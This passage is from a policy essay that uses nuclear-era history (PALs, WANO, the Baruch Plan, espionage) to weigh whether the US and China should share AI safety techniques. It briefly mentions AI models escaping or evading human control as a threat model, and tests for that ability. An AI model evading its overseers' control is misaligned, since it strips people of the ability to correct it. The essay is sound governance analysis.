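- The recipient can build or inspect the lock itself. Otherwise it may fear a hidden kill switch, as Pakistan did.
- An explanation of the lock doesn't teach the recipient how to build a more capable model.
- The lock costs little to use, because a company in a hurry can switch off software that slows its model down.
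- The lock doesn't encourage its owner to take bigger risks.

RAND explains the last condition by comparing safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which can let people drive faster. According to RAND, American officials feared that better control over launches would lead Pakistan to keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness. A government that trusts an AI's off switch might likewise put AI in charge of military systems sooner.

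A rule that two people must approve any copying of a model's weights meets most of these conditions, and one official could explain it to another in a sentence. It would prevent some thefts, but it wouldn't restrain a model trying to escape control.

### Which research rivals could do together

Bucknall and colleagues looked at how risky it would be for rivals to share work in four areas of technical safety. They considered the risks that cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. They divided the first risk into speeding up AI everywhere and helping one rival catch up with another. They judged verification and protocols to be easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations.

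| Area | Example | Main worry | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing a training run used | Inspectors learn about a data center's security, or one side hides a flaw that lets it fake compliance | Less challenging |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Countries shape the standards to favor their own companies | Less challenging |
| Infrastructure | Building a shared computing cluster | A partner uses it to build dangerous systems or plants a backdoor | More challenging |
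| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | The test methods improve capability or reveal national secrets | More challenging |

Verification is easier because it can be limited to confirming a claim that both sides already know. If a company says it trained a model on a certain dataset, an inspector needs only a yes or no to check the claim, whereas an inspector who asks what the model was trained on learns something new. The instrument that Los Alamos showed Russian visitors in 2000 worked the same way, displaying only yes or no. To guard against hidden flaws, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in public and paying people who find weaknesses in them.

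Evaluations are harder to share because the techniques that draw out a model's abilities can also improve the model. Researchers found, for example, that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. Rivals could avoid much of this risk by working on less sensitive tests, such as those that check whether a model makes false statements.

The ranking covers only the risks of cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues left the benefits to later research, but under the first section's rule a party has to weigh both. Sheehan thinks that ways of testing for dangerous new abilities, such as designing pathogens or evading human control, would be among the most valuable things for the United States and China to share, but those tests fall in one of the riskier areas.

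### RAND's case for avoiding technical help

RAND's January 2025 commentary is more cautious. It argues for discussing risk-management protocols and incident reporting over technical safety work, because much of that work has other uses. Training based on human ratings can teach a model to support either freedom and equality or Communist Party ideology. A developer can use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack. Even interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful to developers who are short of chips, as Chinese companies are under American export controls.

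American officials could still learn from the nontechnical topics. When RAND's commentary appeared, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still discussing the idea. Sheehan adds that China has built a system for registering and testing models without dramatically slowing innovation. He doesn't want the United States to copy it, because parts of it conflict with free speech, but he thinks Americans could learn from how it works.

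RAND is probably right that talks about how to run a reporting system are low-risk. But the nuclear operators benefited from reading the reports themselves. Discussing reporting rules wouldn't have told the crew at Three Mile Island about the stuck valve at Davis-Besse. Exchanging AI incident reports would be more useful than talks about procedures, but it would also reveal more about each side's models.

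### A general-purpose technology built by companies

Critics of the nuclear comparison often start by pointing out that a nuclear warhead is a weapon, while the same AI model can write software, help a doctor and plan a cyberattack. Governments therefore can't keep all AI secret as they did with bomb designs. Companies also do most AI development, so a government may not know about a danger in time to warn anybody.

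This is a good reason not to copy the way governments handled nuclear weapons. It applies much less to public encryption, where a company designed DES, banks used it and outside researchers tested it. Wide use can also increase shared harm, because rivals whose banks run on the same software are both exposed to its flaws.

Commercial competition makes the nuclear precedent harder to apply to AI companies. WANO shows that companies from hostile blocs can exchange reports, but few of its members compete for the same customers. AI companies do, and each may hope to gain customers from a rival's accident. That hope makes sense for small accidents, but much less for one serious enough to make governments restrict the whole industry.

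### Spillover and cheap copying

Safety research often improves capability too, so a rule against sharing any dual-use research would leave little to share. Sheehan proposes weighing the two effects. If a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, he writes, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt it.

Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on the rival's original accident risk as well as on those percentages. Suppose a rival has a 4% chance of an accident that would do 100 units of harm to the sharer. Making the rival 25% safer lowers that chance to 3%, which is worth 1 unit to the sharer. If the capability gain raises the rival's chance of winning by half a percentage point, and winning is worth 100 units, the sharer loses 0.5 units, so sharing is still worthwhile. But if the original accident risk was only 0.4%, the benefit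 falls to 0.1 units, which is less than the loss. A small gain in capability also matters more in a close race, as the one between American and Chinese developers has become.

The leader may also learn from those behind it. Bucknall and colleagues note that a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in China introduced deep residual networks in 2015, a design that greatly advanced AI everywhere. Sheehan expects that some future safety breakthroughs could come from China too.

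Software is also much easier to copy than a bomb. A country that steals a warhead design still has to make plutonium, but somebody who downloads a model's weights can run it on rented computers. NSCAI called AI algorithms "inherently transmissible," and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that open-weight models catch up with closed ones within a few months. Information that should not have been shared could therefore spread further and faster than it could in the 1960s, and nobody could take it back.

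But easy copying also makes it simpler to share protective software. The Soviet Union needed engineers and factories to turn the idea of a PAL into locks, whereas a repaired program can reach computers in every country within hours. Copying also reduces what a leader loses by sharing. If a rival will have a method within three months anyway, a leader who shares it today loses only three months of advantage. RAND accepts part of this argument but argues that even a lead of months could matter if AI progress speeds up.

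### Disagreement, speed and trust

The effects of a nuclear weapon were clear after Hiroshima, but people still disagree about whether advanced AI could escape human control. A government that considers this very unlikely won't give up much to prevent it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the superpowers accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty only after each had become vulnerable to the other. They doubt that the major powers will make a similar agreement on AI until those powers agree on what would keep their rivalry stable.

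Agreement on the danger didn't produce cooperation in 1946, however, when the Baruch Plan failed. McNaughton also didn't need Soviet agreement before he described the PAL. A country can share a warning or a technique because of its own concerns and let the recipient decide what to do with it. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* finds that American and Chinese experts already agree in very general terms on which uses are harmful and which countermeasures are reasonable. Before the September 2026 talks, Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to set up a way to define urgent safety concerns.

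The speed of AI development is a more serious difficulty. The Joint Verification Experiment took place 14 years after the treaty it was meant to help, and the American-Russian exchange on warhead safety began six years after that. AI developers can release several generations of models in six years. If sharing complex techniques requires the kind of trust that Jeffrey Ding describes, rivals may not have time to build it.

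Sheehan proposes a form of cooperation that doesn't depend on trust, which he calls "AI safety in parallel." Each country takes precautions for its own reasons, whatever the other does, and tells the other about emerging threats and useful methods. The two don't bargain over who will take which precautions. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* supports this approach. Sheehan thinks American officials could learn in such talks whether their Chinese counterparts really understand a risk, and so would be less likely to assume the worst about them.

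Sheehan's approach could start immediately, but understanding a risk doesn't guarantee action. The chief designer of the Soviet RBMK reactor learned about its control-rod fault in 1983 and never made the changes he had announced. Sheehan acknowledges that his approach can't guarantee safety and may not be enough. It also doesn't give either side a way to slow down on the condition that the other does too, which competitors need in some models of a race.

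### Checking compliance

Satellites can photograph missile silos but can't show what a data center is computing. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called arms control for AI weapons "currently technically unverifiable." *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* argues that some problems in verifying restrictions on advanced AI may have no technical solution. It also finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

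This is a strong argument against relying on an agreement to pause or limit AI, but a weaker one against sharing safety information, because the sharer usually doesn't need to check that the recipient uses it. The United States could not inspect Soviet warheads for locks in 1962, but it stood to lose little if the Soviets ignored the idea. A recipient can also test a protective technique before using it.

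Where checking is necessary, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests zero-knowledge methods, which use cryptography to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A company might prove that a training run had stayed under an agreed limit without showing its code or data. Such a proof covers only the computers it is set up for, so inspectors would also have to track chips to rule out a secret data center. The paper describes a joint development project with China as unlikely because of the risk of espionage, but suggests that an allied project could monitor AI and exchange information as countries do under arms-control treaties.

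### The value of a decisive lead

The most difficult objection is that if AI can speed up its own development, the leading country could quickly become far more powerful than any rival. President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes fears that the leading country could find its rivals' missile submarines or build a nearly perfect missile defense, and so escape nuclear retaliation.

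The invented example from the first section shows how this affects the decision to share. Sharing the information lowers the rival's accident risk by 2 percentage points but raises its chance of winning by 1 point, and the political harm is set at 0.5.

| What the holder believes | Accident loss | Value of winning | Benefit of sharing | Cost of sharing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | 100 | 2 | 1.5 | Share |
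| Winning is ten times as valuable | 100 | 1,000 | 2 | 10.5 | Withhold |
| An accident is also ten times as bad | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 10.5 | Share |

A decisive lead therefore doesn't rule out sharing if a loss of control would be equally decisive. But a government that expects a decisive lead and doubts the risk of losing control will withhold almost anything that helps a rival. In the last row, a holder who thinks the information lowers the accident risk by only 0.2 points would calculate a benefit of 2 from sharing it, and would keep it secret.

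The lead may also be worth less than its advocates expect. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945, but it couldn't use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a far more intelligent AI, and other analysts think spies would soon erase any advantage. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, examines whether AI that matches human abilities would change the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive power to more people. If it mainly spreads that power, the winner gains less and has more to fear from other people's mistakes, and so has more reason to share protective techniques.

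### The safety case for secrecy

Some kinds of openness could make a race more dangerous. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*, warns that publishing source code, scientific results and possibly capabilities could bring competitors closer together just as advanced AI arrives. A developer with a one-year lead can use a safety method that takes three months and stay ahead, but one with a one-month lead would fall behind. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes a model of races in which a large lead for one project is best for safety, so a spy who narrows the lead makes an accident more likely.

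Openness can also help people who aren't in the race. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect that under light regulation, companies will openly release models that could help someone develop a biological weapon. They rate the risk of misuse as high under light regulation and low if a single US government project controls the technology. But they rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both cases, and they think the government project would be more likely to lead to war. These are the judgments of two researchers who favor an international halt. Still, secrecy would plausibly do more to keep a dangerous model away from terrorists than to make the model obey its developers.

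A cautious leader also has to keep its secrets long enough to use its lead for safety research. Ord (2022) estimates from the history of the atomic bomb that an AI project's key ideas would leak within about two months to two years, even with security as good as that at Los Alamos. Ord concludes that developers can't put off safety research until they are close to building very powerful AI and then rely on a secret lead for the time to finish it.

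Two months would leave almost no time for extra precautions, but two years could be enough for a good deal of safety work. A rival can't always use a stolen idea at once. Soviet spies had the design of the plutonium bomb by 1945, but the Soviet Union didn't test a bomb until 1949, partly because it had to produce the plutonium. An AI developer that stole ideas would still need chips and time to train a model, but one that stole the finished weights could start using the model almost immediately.

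Ord acknowledges that the Soviet Union had unusual advantages, such as recruits from communist groups at Western universities, but expects spying to remain very effective. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, future AI spies may act for money, for their country or from a belief in open-source software, and developers may not be able to stop them. In the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Christopher Painter says experts disagree about how far a company can protect its models from a state determined to steal them.

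Trying to hide something can also draw attention to it. The first version of the Smyth Report included a sentence about reactor poisoning, the effect of xenon on a reactor. Officials had meant to keep the problem secret, so they removed the sentence from the second version. Ord recounts that Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence, noticed the deletion and realized the problem was important.

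In *International control of powerful technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) expect secrecy to play an important and perhaps harmful role in efforts to control a new technology, as it did with the Baruch Plan. A government that hid its best AI model from foreign spies might also hide it from the legislators and safety researchers who could spot a problem.

Developers can share some information and keep the rest secret. Bostrom finds that openness about safety measures and goals is plausibly good in both the short and the long run. A company could publish how it contains a model and keep its training methods secret, much as McNaughton described the locks without describing the warheads. This separation is hardest for tests of dangerous abilities, because the method for detecting such an ability may also help someone create it.

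### What an analogy can do

Because of these differences, governments can't simply copy nuclear institutions for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, which reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history, finds that an analogy can be useful in some ways even if the technologies aren't very similar.

One use of this history is to provide concepts for thinking about AI. During the Cold War, mutual assured destruction meant that neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Some researchers have adapted this into "mutual assured AI malfunction," in which countries hold back from trying to dominate through AI because their rivals could sabotage the attempt. The comparison also makes a weakness in the idea easier to see. Barnett and Scher point out that the threat of sabotage works only if countries can see enough of each other's projects to know when to act,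 and are able to disrupt them.

The history can also show what to avoid. Stalin's suspicion of the Baruch Plan suggests that China would reject an AI agreement that made an American lead permanent. Researchers who considered inspecting AI the way the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear material found software too hard to monitor. Some turned to chips instead, because chips are physical and come from few suppliers.

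The review finds that nuclear history makes bold proposals easier to discuss. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the 1946 Baruch Plan, so a similar proposal for AI isn't absurd. But the plan failed, so it isn't evidence that such control would work.

The review's method probably favors people who find the comparison helpful, because it included only works that examined nuclear history or theory and made recommendations for AI. An article that only argued that the technologies were too different wouldn't have qualified. The review does cite such critics and accepts many of the differences they describe.

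The most useful comparison may also change as AI develops. Early studies in the review often looked at the 1940s, when scientists tried to control a technology that didn't yet exist. More recent ones often look at treaties and safety regulation. A researcher deciding whether to publish a new training method can still learn from Szilárd's attempts to keep fission secret, while an official designing a channel for reporting AI incidents would learn more from the 1971 US-Soviet accident agreement and the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO).
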